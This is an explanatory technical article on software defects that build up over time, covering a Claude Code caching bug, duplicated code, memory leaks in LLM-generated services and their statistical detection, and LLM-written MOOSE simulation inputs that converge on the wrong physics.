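A program can also clear stored data too often, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened.

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also caches the conversation to make successive requests cheaper and faster, but drops the cached text after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, the company released a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the cached text would already be gone, Claude Code would remove old reasoning to shorten the first new request. After that, it was supposed to go back to sending the full reasoning.

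Instead, it removed all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The stale information was that the session had just been idle, which was no longer true after one request.

The model lost more of its reasoning as the session went on. If a user came back from lunch and sent ten more messages, then by the tenth the model had only the latest block of reasoning, when it should have had the reasoning from the previous nine turns. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn disappeared too. Claude kept working, but users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The change was meant to save money, but it probably cost some users more, because the repeated removals meant that requests no longer matched the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their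 usage limits sooner than expected.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short test would not include. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Two other changes had lowered quality for different groups of users around the same time, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline.

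Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the faulty change. It later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review that change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic does not say whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code.

### Screens that disagree with the database

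Each open browser tab holds its own copy of the data its web page displays. The number of copies therefore depends on how many people are using the program, so the programmer can't list them in advance.

Suppose two clerks in a shop open the page for the same book, which shows five in stock. The first clerk sells two, and the page saves the stock as three. The second clerk's page still shows five, so when that clerk sells one, the page saves the stock as four. The shop now has two books, but the database records four. This is worse than a stale index, because the stale number has overwritten the correct one. The page could avoid this by sending the change, "minus one", and leaving the subtraction to the database.

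DAPLab found broadly similar mismatches in AI-built applications. Its researchers built applications step by step with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit, with all testing as of November 2025. They recorded every failure, from minor display bugs to crashes, and sorted hundreds of them into nine patterns. In one pattern, which they call state management failures, agents often mishandle data shared by several parts of an application, particularly when reorganising the code, and struggle to work out what the application needs to store.

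DAPLab's misordered to-do list, in which the user drags Task 1 below Task 3, could result from code that updates only the dragged task. If the database stores a position for each task, the code should move Task 2 to position 1, Task 3 to position 2 and Task 1 to position 3. Updating only Task 1 leaves Tasks 1 and 3 both at position 3. If the program puts the older task first in a tie, the stored order is then 2, 1, 3. The browser may still show 2, 3, 1 because it moved the row on the screen, so the user would see the wrong order only after reloading the page.

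DAPLab also observed agents adding redundant columns to databases. When a column repeats information stored elsewhere, all code that changes that information must update the column too. The study shows that these failures occur with widely used tools, but it doesn't report how often they occur and has no hand-written applications for comparison.

### Duplicated code and missed fixes

Duplicated code can also become inconsistent when someone changes only one copy. In the bookshop, the expression `title.lower().split()` appears in both `add` and `sell`. It leaves the comma attached when it splits "Emma, annotated", so the book is indexed under "emma," and a search for "emma" doesn't find it. Suppose someone corrects this in `add` only. New copies of the book are now indexed under "emma", but when one is sold, `sell` still looks under "emma,". The entry under "emma" remains, so searches return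 books that the shop no longer has.

DAPLab reports that agents often write near-identical functions where one shared function would do. In its example, an agent put the same code for connecting to an outside service into two functions, one that fetches users and one that fetches products. If the access token changes, someone has to find and update every copy.

Programmers call copies of code *clones*. In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, first presented in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues measured how often clones lead to faults in code written by people. They searched five systems, four of them commercial, for groups of clones, including groups whose copies had come to differ slightly. Then they asked each system's developers whether the differences were deliberate and, if not, whether they were faults.

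| Groups of clones | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,427 |
| With differences between the copies | 724 |
| With unintended differences | 203 |
| With a confirmed fault | 107 |

About half of the unintended differences were faults in software already in use. Of these 107 faults, 17 could crash the system or lose data, 44 caused wrong behaviour that users could see, such as default values that differed between similar forms, and 46 had effects that users could not see. The proportion of unintended differences was lowest, at 10 percent, in an old insurance system written in Cobol. Its maintainers told the researchers that they routinely searched for duplicates when they changed code.

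*On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), a later study of three Java systems at one company, found a weaker connection. Of the clones that differed slightly, 17 percent contained faults, and developers had fixed half of those faults consistently across the copies. The study suggests that some developers knew about the copies, which may explain the weak link. On this evidence, duplicates do most harm when the person making a fix doesn't know that another copy exists, as is likely when they haven't read the code an agent wrote.

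The agent fixing a bug can also miss some of the places that need to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on bugs that require edits in several places. For one bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, three of the four made the same incomplete repair. They converted the data at the start of a function and left the rest of the code unchanged.

In one example from *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same project, an agent running GPT-5.5 edited only two of the four files changed in the reference fix. It then fixed the next bug correctly, but a test for that bug still failed because the earlier fix was incomplete. The missing edits may not have involved duplicated code, but fixing duplicated code also requires finding every place that needs the change.

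### Whether AI tools produce more duplicates

Measurements of how much code duplication has grown differ. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises the company's study of 211 million lines of code, in which copied code rose from 8 percent of changes in 2021 to 18 percent in 2025. Over the same period, moved code, a sign that developers are reorganising existing code for reuse, fell from 25 percent to less than 10 percent. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports on a newer study by GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. In that study, duplication, counted as five or more consecutive repeated lines, rose by 81 percent, although GitClear's chief executive said that the increase had slowed.

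These figures cover all code, written with or without AI. The newer study classes a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) as AI-assisted. If commits were of equal size and duplication in the other three quarters had stayed the same, duplication in the AI-assisted quarter would have to be more than four times the old level to produce an 81 percent rise overall. Either AI-assisted code is extremely repetitive, there is more of it than the study identified, or people working without AI are also duplicating more.

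Direct comparisons of agents' and people's code have produced mixed results. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 617 proposed changes to one Python project, crewAI. They used a language model to compare every new function with the project's existing ones, which can detect functions that do the same job with different code. They scored each change by its most redundant function. Agents' changes averaged 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's. However, this method tends to give lower scores to changes that add few functions, and results from one project may not apply to others.

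In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected code whose comments credited an AI tool and matched it with older, human-written code from the same projects. Duplicated lines made up 14 percent of the AI-generated code and 28 percent of the human-written code. The difference was mostly due to human-written code repeating lines from other files.

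The two results could both be right if people paste code and agents rewrite it, since a tool that looks for repeated text would miss many rewritten copies. But Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, also compared functions by meaning, in 50 long-lived projects at three dates from 2021 to 2026. Similarity fell in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. The density of duplicated lines rose by 8 percent where agents were the first visible AI tool and fell by 1 percent where developers already used AI-equipped editors, but neither change was statistically significant. In established projects, at least, duplication does not seem to rise sharply soon after agents are adopted.

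The evidence of a build-up is stronger where an agent repeatedly extends its own code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages. The share of lines that were duplicated or needlessly wordy rose in 75.5 percent of runs. On average, this share was 2.3 times as high as in 473 Python projects from public repositories. Instructions to write clean code reduced the initial share by up to a third, but it then grew just as fast.

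Reviewing each change may not prevent this. In *Failing Faster*, the programmer pragdave describes adding features to a drawing program with Claude while reviewing the changes and steering the work. After 18 hours over five evenings, new features were taking longer and breaking old ones. When he read through the code, he found a lot of duplication and "local fixes to global problems". He blames himself for not tidying the code, rather than the AI, and says that human teams he had advised used to take 18 months or more to get their code into that state.

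## Services that leak memory and slow down over days

The bookshop's import function left some stored copies out of date. A program can also store everything correctly and never delete any of it. Its answers are right, but it uses a little more memory every hour until it slows down or stops. This is a common form of software aging, in which a program gets worse the longer it runs, as the Patriot's clock did.

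Suppose the bookshop's website gives each order a number. If a customer's connection drops and the browser sends the order again, the program recognises the number and doesn't charge twice:

```python
receipts = {}                          # order number -> receipt

@app.post("/order")
def place_order(order):
    if order.number not in receipts:
        receipts[order.number] = charge(order)
    return receipts[order.number]
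```

The function handles every order correctly, but it never removes old receipts. A repeated order usually arrives within minutes, so a stored receipt is no longer useful after an hour. Python automatically frees data that the program can no longer reach, but the program can still reach every receipt through `receipts`.

If the shop takes 3,000 orders an hour and each receipt occupies 10 KB, memory use grows by 30 MB an hour. During a ten-minute test, it grows by only 5 MB. A server with 12 GB of free memory runs out after 400 hours, or about 17 days. Each new release restarts the program and empties the table, so if the developers release weekly, the leak may cause no trouble until releases pause for a three-week holiday.

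### Files, connections, listeners and timers

A program can run out of other resources before it runs out of memory. Linux often limits a program to 1,024 open files and network connections at a time. If a function closes its file only when the rest of its work succeeds, each failed request leaves one file open. At five failures an hour, the program reaches the limit after about eight and a half days. From then on, even valid requests fail with an error about too many open files, which probably points to a different part of the code from the function that left them open.

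A *listener* is a function that the program calls whenever a particular event happens, such as a price change. If the bookshop adds a listener for each visitor and never removes it, 100 visits an hour leave 2,400 listeners after a day. At 0.05 milliseconds each, they add 120 milliseconds to every price change. Repeating timers that nobody cancels have a similar effect. Python finds an entry in a large dictionary about as fast as in a small one, so the table of receipts slows the program only when memory is nearly full and the operating system starts moving data to the disk. The operating system may instead kill the program.

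Restarting the program clears all of this, so many operators schedule restarts. In the bookshop, though, a restart also erases the receipts from the last few minutes, so a customer who resends an order at that moment pays twice. Langner and Andrzejak (2013), in *Detection and Root Cause Analysis of Memory-Related Software Aging Defects*, list such restarts among the consequences of finding these defects late, and write that people usually discover the defects only once the software is in production.

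### Four generated services over 50 hours

Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) tested whether AI-generated services degrade as they run in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*. They gave four tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, to Bolt, a platform that generates whole applications from a written description. The resulting JavaScript services merged images into an animated GIF, managed credit card passwords, listed the processes running on a server, and checked whether another service was online. All four passed functional tests beforehand. A second computer then sent each service requests from ten parallel threads for 50 hours while a script recorded the server's memory use.

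Memory use grew in all four. The last column below shows how much response time would have changed over the run if its trend had been steady.

| Service | Memory growth (MB per hour) | Average response time (ms) | Change over 50 hours (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 5.5 | 2,646 | +38 |
| Credit card manager | 37.7 | 12.3 | −2.5 |
| Process monitor | 2.1 | 16.4 | +0.3 |
| Uptime checker | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

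The paper gives inconsistent units for two response-time trends. In one place it reports that the credit card manager's response time fell by 50 milliseconds an hour, which is impossible for a service that takes 12 milliseconds on average. The table above uses the units that fit the published confidence intervals.

According to the paper's text, the credit card manager's memory use grew by about 1.5 GB in 50 hours, or 30 MB an hour, the same rate as the bookshop's leak. The estimated trend in the table implies growth of nearly 1.9 GB over the same period, which would fill 12 GB in 13 days instead of 17. At either rate, memory use would grow by about 5 or 6 MB during a ten-minute test, which no one would notice on a machine using more than 2 GB.

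The response times followed no common pattern. The image converter had two spikes, at about 18 and 41 hours. The credit card manager slowed sharply around hour 25 and then recovered. The process monitor got faster at first, and its response times began to rise steadily only after about 25 hours, so a 24-hour test would have missed the slowdown.

### Testing for a trend

Memory use goes up and down all the time, so researchers need a way to separate a trend from fluctuations. Both this study and its successor use the Mann–Kendall test to decide whether there is a trend and Sen's slope to estimate its size. Five made-up readings are enough to work through both:

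| Hour | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (MB) | 1,000 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |

The Mann–Kendall test compares each reading with every later one, which makes ten pairs for five readings. The later reading is higher in nine pairs and lower in one (1,330 and 1,300), so the test statistic S, the difference between these counts, is 9 − 1 = 8. If there were no trend, all 120 possible orders of the readings would be equally likely, and five of them give an S of 8 or more. The probability of so strong a rise by chance is therefore 5/120, or 4.2 percent, which is below the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. For a trend in either direction, the probability doubles to 8.3 percent.

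Sen's slope uses the same ten pairs. For each pair, we divide the change in memory by the hours between the readings. The sorted results are −3, 15, 28.5, 29, 30, 30, 30, 33, 45 and 60 MB per hour. The estimate is their median, 30 MB per hour.

PNNL's *Nonparametric Estimate of Trend*, a guide from a US government laboratory, points out that unusual readings have little effect on Sen's slope. If a burst of activity had pushed the last reading to 6,000 MB, Sen's slope would rise to 46.5, while the slope of an ordinary least-squares line would rise from 29.7 to 105.7. S would still be 8, since it ignores the size of each difference.

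A significant result doesn't prove a leak, because memory use can rise for harmless reasons. Suppose a program's memory use stays level for 20 readings, jumps once when the program loads a library, and stays level for another 20. Every reading after the jump is higher than every reading before it, which makes 400 rising pairs. The small fluctuations within each half roughly cancel out, so S is near 400. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 times, yet the program has no leak. A cache that fills up to a fixed limit produces a similar result.

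*On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging* (Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2013) measured how often this test for trends raises false alarms. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly requested blocks of memory and failed to release 0, 0.5 or 1 percent of them. The free memory of the whole machine shrank in every run, even without a leak, and the test almost always reported a trend. Measuring only the program's own memory worked much better, although false alarms persisted under heavy load. When the researchers applied the test to only the latest 40 readings, it also missed many real leaks. Using all the readings since the start made it more reliable, but that takes longer.

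The test also assumes that the readings are independent, so PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend* advises leaving enough time between them. Memory readings taken every few seconds violate this assumption, because a program usually holds almost the same data as it did a moment earlier. One chance rise then raises hundreds of later readings, and the test counts each one as separate evidence of a trend.

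Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, corrected for this when they tested software that runs language models. The correlation between successive memory readings was about 0.99, so the correction multiplied the slope's variance by (1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 199. For estimating the slope, the 25,920 readings from a 36-hour run were therefore worth only about 130 independent ones. Even so, they found statistically significant growth in the serving process's private memory in every setup, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. User-visible response times hardly changed.

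The two studies of generated services describe no such correction, so the tiny probabilities they report make their results look more certain than they are. Both studies also measured the memory of the whole machine, which is the measurement that produced false alarms for Machida and colleagues.

### Twelve services in three languages

In the follow-up, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had Bolt write the four services in JavaScript, ChatGPT write them in Python and Gemini write them in Rust. They regenerated any program that failed the functional tests and corrected no code by hand. They then ran each of the 12 services under load for 48 hours.

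The table gives memory growth in MB per hour. An asterisk marks the services whose response time and throughput (the number of requests handled per second) also got significantly worse.

| Service | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card manager | 1.9 | 2.2* | 1.4* |
| Image converter | 4.4* | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Process monitor | 1.3* | 2.3 | 1.6* |
| Uptime checker | 1.7* | 2.8 | 2.1* |

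Memory growth was significant in every case except the Rust image converter. That service showed a significant rise in response time, but the researchers attribute it largely to a single spike. The table can't be used to rank the languages, because each was paired with a different AI model and web framework.

Most of these trends are small. At the statistically significant rates in the table, 12 GB of free memory would last between about four months and a year. The JavaScript image converter slowed by about 20 milliseconds. The Rust credit card manager's response time rose by about 3.5 millionths of a second over the whole run, a statistically significant change of no practical importance. But it also had the largest loss of throughput, so a service can lose capacity while its response time barely changes.

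The JavaScript credit card manager gained 1.9 MB an hour in the later study, compared with 37.7 MB an hour in the earlier one. Part of the difference may be due to the threads sending requests every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.01. Bolt can also write different code from the same description. The 1.5 GB result comes from one run of one program, and the closest thing to a repetition did not reproduce it.

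It is unclear how much of the remaining growth comes from the services themselves. Santos and colleagues measured memory across the whole machine because a service may use several processes that share memory, which makes it hard to assign memory to any one of them. They accept that the operating system and background programs may contribute, and that the trends don't prove that the applications leak. The growth rates are fairly similar across very different programs, as they would be if the growth came from a background common to all of them. But the Rust image converter ran on the same kind of machine and gained only 0.4 MB an hour, so constant background growth can't explain most of the growth in the others.

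### Causes in the generated code

To look for causes, the researchers ran four conventional code-analysis tools and then had AI agents review the code. Two agents examined each program in parallel, and a third discarded findings unrelated to performance or resources.

One of the two main problems they found was stored data with no deletion, size limit or expiry date, as in the bookshop. The Python and Rust credit card managers kept records in memory, in tables that could grow with every new phone number and card. All three uptime checkers could accumulate service records in the same way. Rust's strict memory rules don't prevent this. Rust frees data when the part of the program that owns it is finished with it, but a table shared by all requests stays in use until the program ends.

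The other problem was incomplete cleanup. The JavaScript image converter deletes the uploaded images only after it sends the finished GIF. If the conversion fails, the program jumps to its error handler, which sends an error message but doesn't delete the files. Putting the deletion in a `finally` block, which runs whether or not an error occurs, would fix this. Some programs also started external commands without a time limit, so a command that hangs could stay in memory indefinitely.

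Santos and colleagues rate the match between the code and the measured decline as strong in five of the 12 services, which is generous. The load test sent a limited set of values in a fixed rotation, and a table indexed by those values stops growing once it contains them all. Leftover image files take up disk space, so they don't obviously explain rising memory use either. For the Rust process monitor, which got worse on all three measures, the review found no mechanism that would build up over time. The defects in the code are real, but they may not have caused the decline measured in the 48-hour runs.

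### Hand-written services age too

The researchers also tested three Python services written by people, which they had found by searching GitHub for programs with similar functions and of similar size. Memory use grew faster in all three than in the generated versions:

| Python service | Generated (MB per hour) | Hand-written (MB per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 2.3 | 3.3 |
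| Uptime checker | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The hand-written process monitor and uptime checker also slowed down and lost throughput, while none of these three generated services did. The uptime checker's response time rose by 4.1 milliseconds an hour. Given its average of 172 milliseconds, a steady rise at that rate would take it from about 73 to 270 milliseconds over the run. Apart from the Rust image converter, which had a spike, none of the generated services in the table of 12 slowed nearly as much.

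These results count against the idea that AI-generated services are especially prone to aging, but three pairs are too few to show that hand-written ones are worse. The programs also differ in their libraries and data storage. The credit card manager, the only generated Python service that got worse on every measure, had no hand-written version for comparison.

The services also did different amounts of work. *A Case Study on Software Aging in LLM-Generated Python Applications* (Costa, Santos and colleagues), which appears to report the same Python runs, gives an average response time of 13.5 seconds for the generated image converter. With ten threads each waiting that long for a reply, it can have handled only about 0.74 requests a second, while the hand-written one handled 1.57. Memory grew by about 1.4 kilobytes per request in the generated service and 1.5 in the hand-written one. If the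 growth depends on the number of requests, the two aged at practically the same rate.

### The cost of soak tests

A *soak test* runs a program under load for hours or days to find this kind of decline. Running each of the 12 generated and three hand-written services once for 48 hours took 720 hours, the equivalent of 30 days on a single server. A coding agent can change a program several times in an afternoon, and any of those changes can introduce a leak, but few teams will wait two days to test each one.

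A soak test has to run long enough for the leak to exceed ordinary fluctuations in memory use. If memory use normally varies by 50 MB, a leak of 30 MB an hour exceeds that in less than two hours, but a leak of 2 MB an hour, typical of the 2026 study, takes more than a day.

Heavier traffic can shorten the test. If a test machine sends the bookshop 100 orders a second, memory use grows by 3.6 GB an hour and the leak is obvious within ten minutes. Each order needs a different number, because a script that repeats the same 100 orders adds only 100 receipts to the table, about 1 MB, and then memory use stops growing. Heavier traffic also doesn't reveal time-dependent leaks any sooner. One of Cotroneo and Cukic's setups leaked faster under a lighter load, losing 103 kilobytes an hour at less than a third of its usual load, compared with 31 at the usual load.

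Testers can also give the program less memory. With 500 MB free instead of 12 GB, the bookshop would fail after about 17 hours instead of 17 days. The leak grows no faster, but testers can see what happens when memory runs out. A two-day test on a large server would end before that happened.

Another way to save time is to compare the new version of a program with an older one under the same load. Growth that both versions share, such as a cache filling up, cancels out. Matias, de Sena and colleagues (2016), in *Software Aging Detection Based on Differential Analysis*, tried this on a widely used application, comparing two later versions with a leak-free baseline. Langner and Andrzejak (2013), in *Detecting Software Aging in a Cloud Computing Framework by Comparing Development Versions*, propose comparing successive development versions so that developers find a leak soon after introducing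 it. A service that an AI model has just generated from scratch has no earlier version to compare against.

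## Simulations that converge while solving the wrong equations

A new scientific simulation often has no earlier version or known result to check against. The user can see that the program ran to the end and that the curves look smooth. Many simulation programs also report that they have *converged*, meaning that their numbers satisfy the equations in the program to within a small tolerance. But those may not be the equations the user intended, and even when they are, small errors can build up over thousands of steps.

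### Numerical drift

A weight that bounces on a spring without friction should keep the same energy for ever. If x is its position, v its velocity and ω a number that sets how fast it oscillates, its acceleration is −ω²x. A program can move it forward in short time steps of length dt:

```python
for step in range(n_steps):
    a = -w**2 * x
    x = x + v * dt
    v = v + a * dt
```

This is the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to step an equation through time. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values of x and v after one step gives

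(v − ω²x·dt)² + ω²(x + v·dt)² = (v² + ω²x²) · (1 + (ω·dt)²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω·dt)², whatever the weight is doing at the time. With ω·dt = 0.01, that adds one part in 10,000 per step:

| Steps | Oscillations | Energy | Width of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | × 1.01 | × 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | × 1.11 | × 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 16 | × 2.7 | × 1.65 |
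| 100,000 | 159 | × 22,000 | × 148 |

In a 100-step trial, the swing is half a percent too wide, which is too little to see. Over a long run, the weight moves almost exactly as if a small force were pushing it in the direction it was already going, like friction with the wrong sign. Every line of the code matches the textbook equation, but the result is close to the solution of an equation that includes this extra force.

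Halving the time step only halves the rate of growth, so after 16 oscillations the energy is still 1.65 times too high. Swapping the last two lines of the loop works much better, though a reviewer could easily think their order is a matter of taste. After the swap, the position update uses the new velocity instead of the old one, a method called symplectic Euler. *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) explains that this method exactly conserves a quantity close to the true energy. For the spring, that quantity is v² + ω²x² − ω²·dt·x·v, and the true energy stays within about half a percent of its starting value however long the program runs.

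People who simulate stars and planets routinely monitor total energy for this reason. *ReLaTS* (2026), a paper on simulating systems held together by gravity, treats a relative energy error above about 10⁻⁴ as a sign that the solution is unphysical. Both versions of the spring fail by that standard, since explicit Euler's error reaches 10⁻⁴ on the first step and the symplectic version's energy oscillates by more than that. Only a plot of energy against time shows the difference, with explicit Euler's energy climbing while the symplectic version's keeps returning to its starting value.

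Good energy conservation doesn't guarantee a correct result. *ReLaTS* points out that infinitely many arrangements of the same bodies have the same total energy, and that a symplectic method can conserve energy while putting a planet at the wrong point on its orbit. Rounding error can also accumulate in extremely long runs, even with methods that otherwise keep the energy within bounds, according to *Fast and Furious* (2026).

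### A converged answer to a different problem

The spring program had the right equation and solved it badly. A program can also solve the wrong equation very well.

A metal rod of length L = 1 metre is heated evenly along its length, with both ends kept at 0 °C. Once the temperature T has settled, it satisfies k·T″ + q = 0, where k is the rod's conductivity and q is the rate of heating. With k = 30 and q = 2,400 in standard units, the temperature peaks in the middle at qL²/(8k) = 10 °C. A simulation program divides the rod into short pieces, writes one algebraic equation for each, and adjusts the temperatures until the *residual*, the amount by which the equations fail to balance, is close to zero.

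MOOSE is a widely used open-source platform for such problems. The main part of an input file for the rod might look like this:

```
[Kernels]
  [conduction]
    type = MatDiffusion
    variable = T
    diffusivity = k
  []
  [heating]
    type = BodyForce
    variable = T
    value = 2400
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [left_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
    boundary = left
    value = 0
  []
[]
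[Materials]
  [rod]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = 'k'
    prop_values = '30'
  []
[]
```

The file has no entry for the right-hand end. MOOSE accepts this, because it treats a boundary with no entry as insulated. All the heat must then leave through the left end, and the rod gets four times as hot. A wrong value of k has a similar effect:

| Input file | Hottest point | Temperature |
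|---|---|---|
| As intended | Middle | 10 °C |
| Right-hand entry missing | Right end | 40 °C |
| k left at 1 | Middle | 300 °C |

All three runs converge, and all three produce a smooth curve.

### How often generated inputs describe the wrong problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes in MOOSE. Its benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each with a reference input written by an expert. The subjects include heat conduction, flow through porous material and the deformation of solids. Three models answered every request once, without feedback. In a second experiment, which produced the last two rows of the table, other models first wrote out the specification they would implement.

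| Model | Inputs that ran | All checks satisfied | Undecided | Confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

A violation means that the input differs from the expert's in at least one term, coefficient, condition or similar item. An input counted as having run if it showed no error within two seconds, which is a lenient test. Counting only inputs that ran to completion hardly changes the result for the first three models, with violations in 39 to 56 percent. Among their 180 violating inputs, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, the same two mistakes as in the rod example.

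Most of these violations affected the results. The researchers solved the three models' inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of the 63 violating inputs that allowed a comparison, 56 gave results that were off by more than 1 percent, and the median error was nearly twice the size of the correct answer. Only six of the 48 inputs that satisfied every check gave results that were off by more than 1 percent.

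The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, so people who leave it on may see fewer errors. The study also had no comparison group of engineers working from the same requests. Experts seem to make such mistakes too, since one revision of the benchmark corrected 38 terms in 34 of the 220 references.

### Reading the equations back from the input

Song and colleagues wrote a verifier that finds the violations without running a simulation or using a language model. It relies on the fact that each object in a MOOSE input file adds one known term to the equations.

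For the rod, the verifier would look up `MatDiffusion` in a table, record a conduction term for T, and trace its coefficient to the `[Materials]` block, where the value is 30. It would also record a heat source of 2,400 from `BodyForce` and a fixed temperature at the left end from `DirichletBC`. After doing the same for the expert's file, it would put both lists into a standard form, so that two conduction terms with coefficients of 10 and 20 count as one with 30. It would then match the items in the two lists. Only the expert's list has a fixed temperature at the right end, so the verifier would report a missing boundary condition. If it met an object that is not in its table, or a value it couldn't trace, it would mark the check as unresolved instead of passing it.

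Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the expert files. They made 962 changes that did not affect the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two, and the verifier accepted them all. A plain comparison of objects and parameters would have wrongly flagged 742 of them. They also made 1,313 changes that did affect the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or deleting a term. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved, and could not rebuild an equation for the other 18.

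The verifier doesn't check the mesh (the division into small pieces) or the time step, so it would have passed both versions of the spring. Two inputs that passed every check described the right problem but gave results that were off by about 100 percent, because the mesh pieces were at least 1 mm wide and the important part of the problem was a layer about 0.3 mm thick. The experts' meshes were even coarser, so the reference solutions were unreliable too.

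### When the specification is wrong

An engineer who asks a model for a simulation has no expert file to compare it with. The closest substitute is the specification that the model extracts from the request before writing the input. Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier's report comparing the input with that specification helps models repair the input. Each model got one repair attempt, with either the report or a simple instruction to check its own work.

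The verifier's report worked better than self-checking for GPT-6 Sol but worse for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. The report can lead a model to change a correct input to match a wrong specification. For example, if the user asks for a conductivity of 30 and the model writes 3 in its specification but 30 in the input, the verifier correctly reports a mismatch, and the model may then change the input to 3. For GPT-5.4 mini, 28 of the 35 inputs that got worse followed this pattern, which almost never occurred with self-checking.

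Running the repaired inputs would not have exposed the damage. More of GPT-5.4's inputs ran after a repair based on the report (143 of 220) than after a self-check (138), but on average they were further from what the user had asked for.

The researchers then corrected the specifications in three steps. For GPT-5.4, the report initially scored 0.037 points below self-checking on a scale from 0 to 1, matched it once a third of the errors were corrected, and ended 0.038 points above it. Checking code against a specification therefore works well if somebody has checked the specification first. Before the corrections, the report made GPT-5.4's inputs worse on average, even though GPT-5.4 had written the most accurate specifications of the seven models tested.

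### A graphene simulation built by a newcomer

MooseBench counts errors in single attempts, while *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows one project over many attempts. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering used GPT and Claude to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The researcher had no experience with MOOSE or with the growth process, in which a thin mixture of gases including methane flows through a hot tube and carbon from the methane settles on copper foil.

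When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, neither assistant ever produced one that converged. Building it in six stages worked. The first stages covered temperature, methane transport and gas flow separately, and the later ones combined them and added the surface chemistry. Each stage's result had to meet a numerical criterion set in advance, but two kinds of error still passed these checks.

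Chiang and He call the first *silent drift*, meaning that a wrong value enters at one stage and nobody looks at it again. Unlike in numerical drift, the value itself stays the same. In the third stage, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second, when the correct speed was 3.45. The gas supply is 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. The tube is at about 1/950 of that pressure and the inlet is at 27 °C, so the gas takes up about 1,040 times as much space, or 1,750 cubic centimetres a second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 345 centimetres a second.

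The stage's criterion was that the gas should move twice as fast in the middle of the tube as at the inlet. This is a ratio, so it holds for 14.6 as well as for 3.45. The error went unnoticed for 13 more prompts, until the sixth stage.

A *false summit* is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. One false summit involved the methane fraction. The gas heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin in the tube, so it expands about fourfold and speeds up. If nothing reacts, density × speed × methane fraction stays constant along the tube. Both assistants left out the density, so their equations kept speed × methane fraction constant instead. Without diffusion, the methane fraction would then fall to about a quarter as the gas sped up.

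In the simulation, diffusion evened out most of this, leaving a dip of less than 1 percent centred on the copper. An attempt to suppress the dip by effectively removing the flow term instead caused the methane fraction to fall to 27 percent of its inlet value. Both patterns looked like the growing graphene was using up methane, which is what the researcher expected to see.

The other false summit arose in a version built with Claude. Graphene leaves less bare copper as it spreads, so the deposition rate should include a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the share already covered. Claude had repeatedly discussed this self-limiting growth but left the factor out. The next version restored it but inverted the formula for gas density. Coverage reached 98.5 percent in half a second instead of on the order of 100 seconds. Chiang and He put the error at about 200-fold, but a relaxation rate they give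 for the corrected model implies nearly half an hour, so the true gap may be larger.

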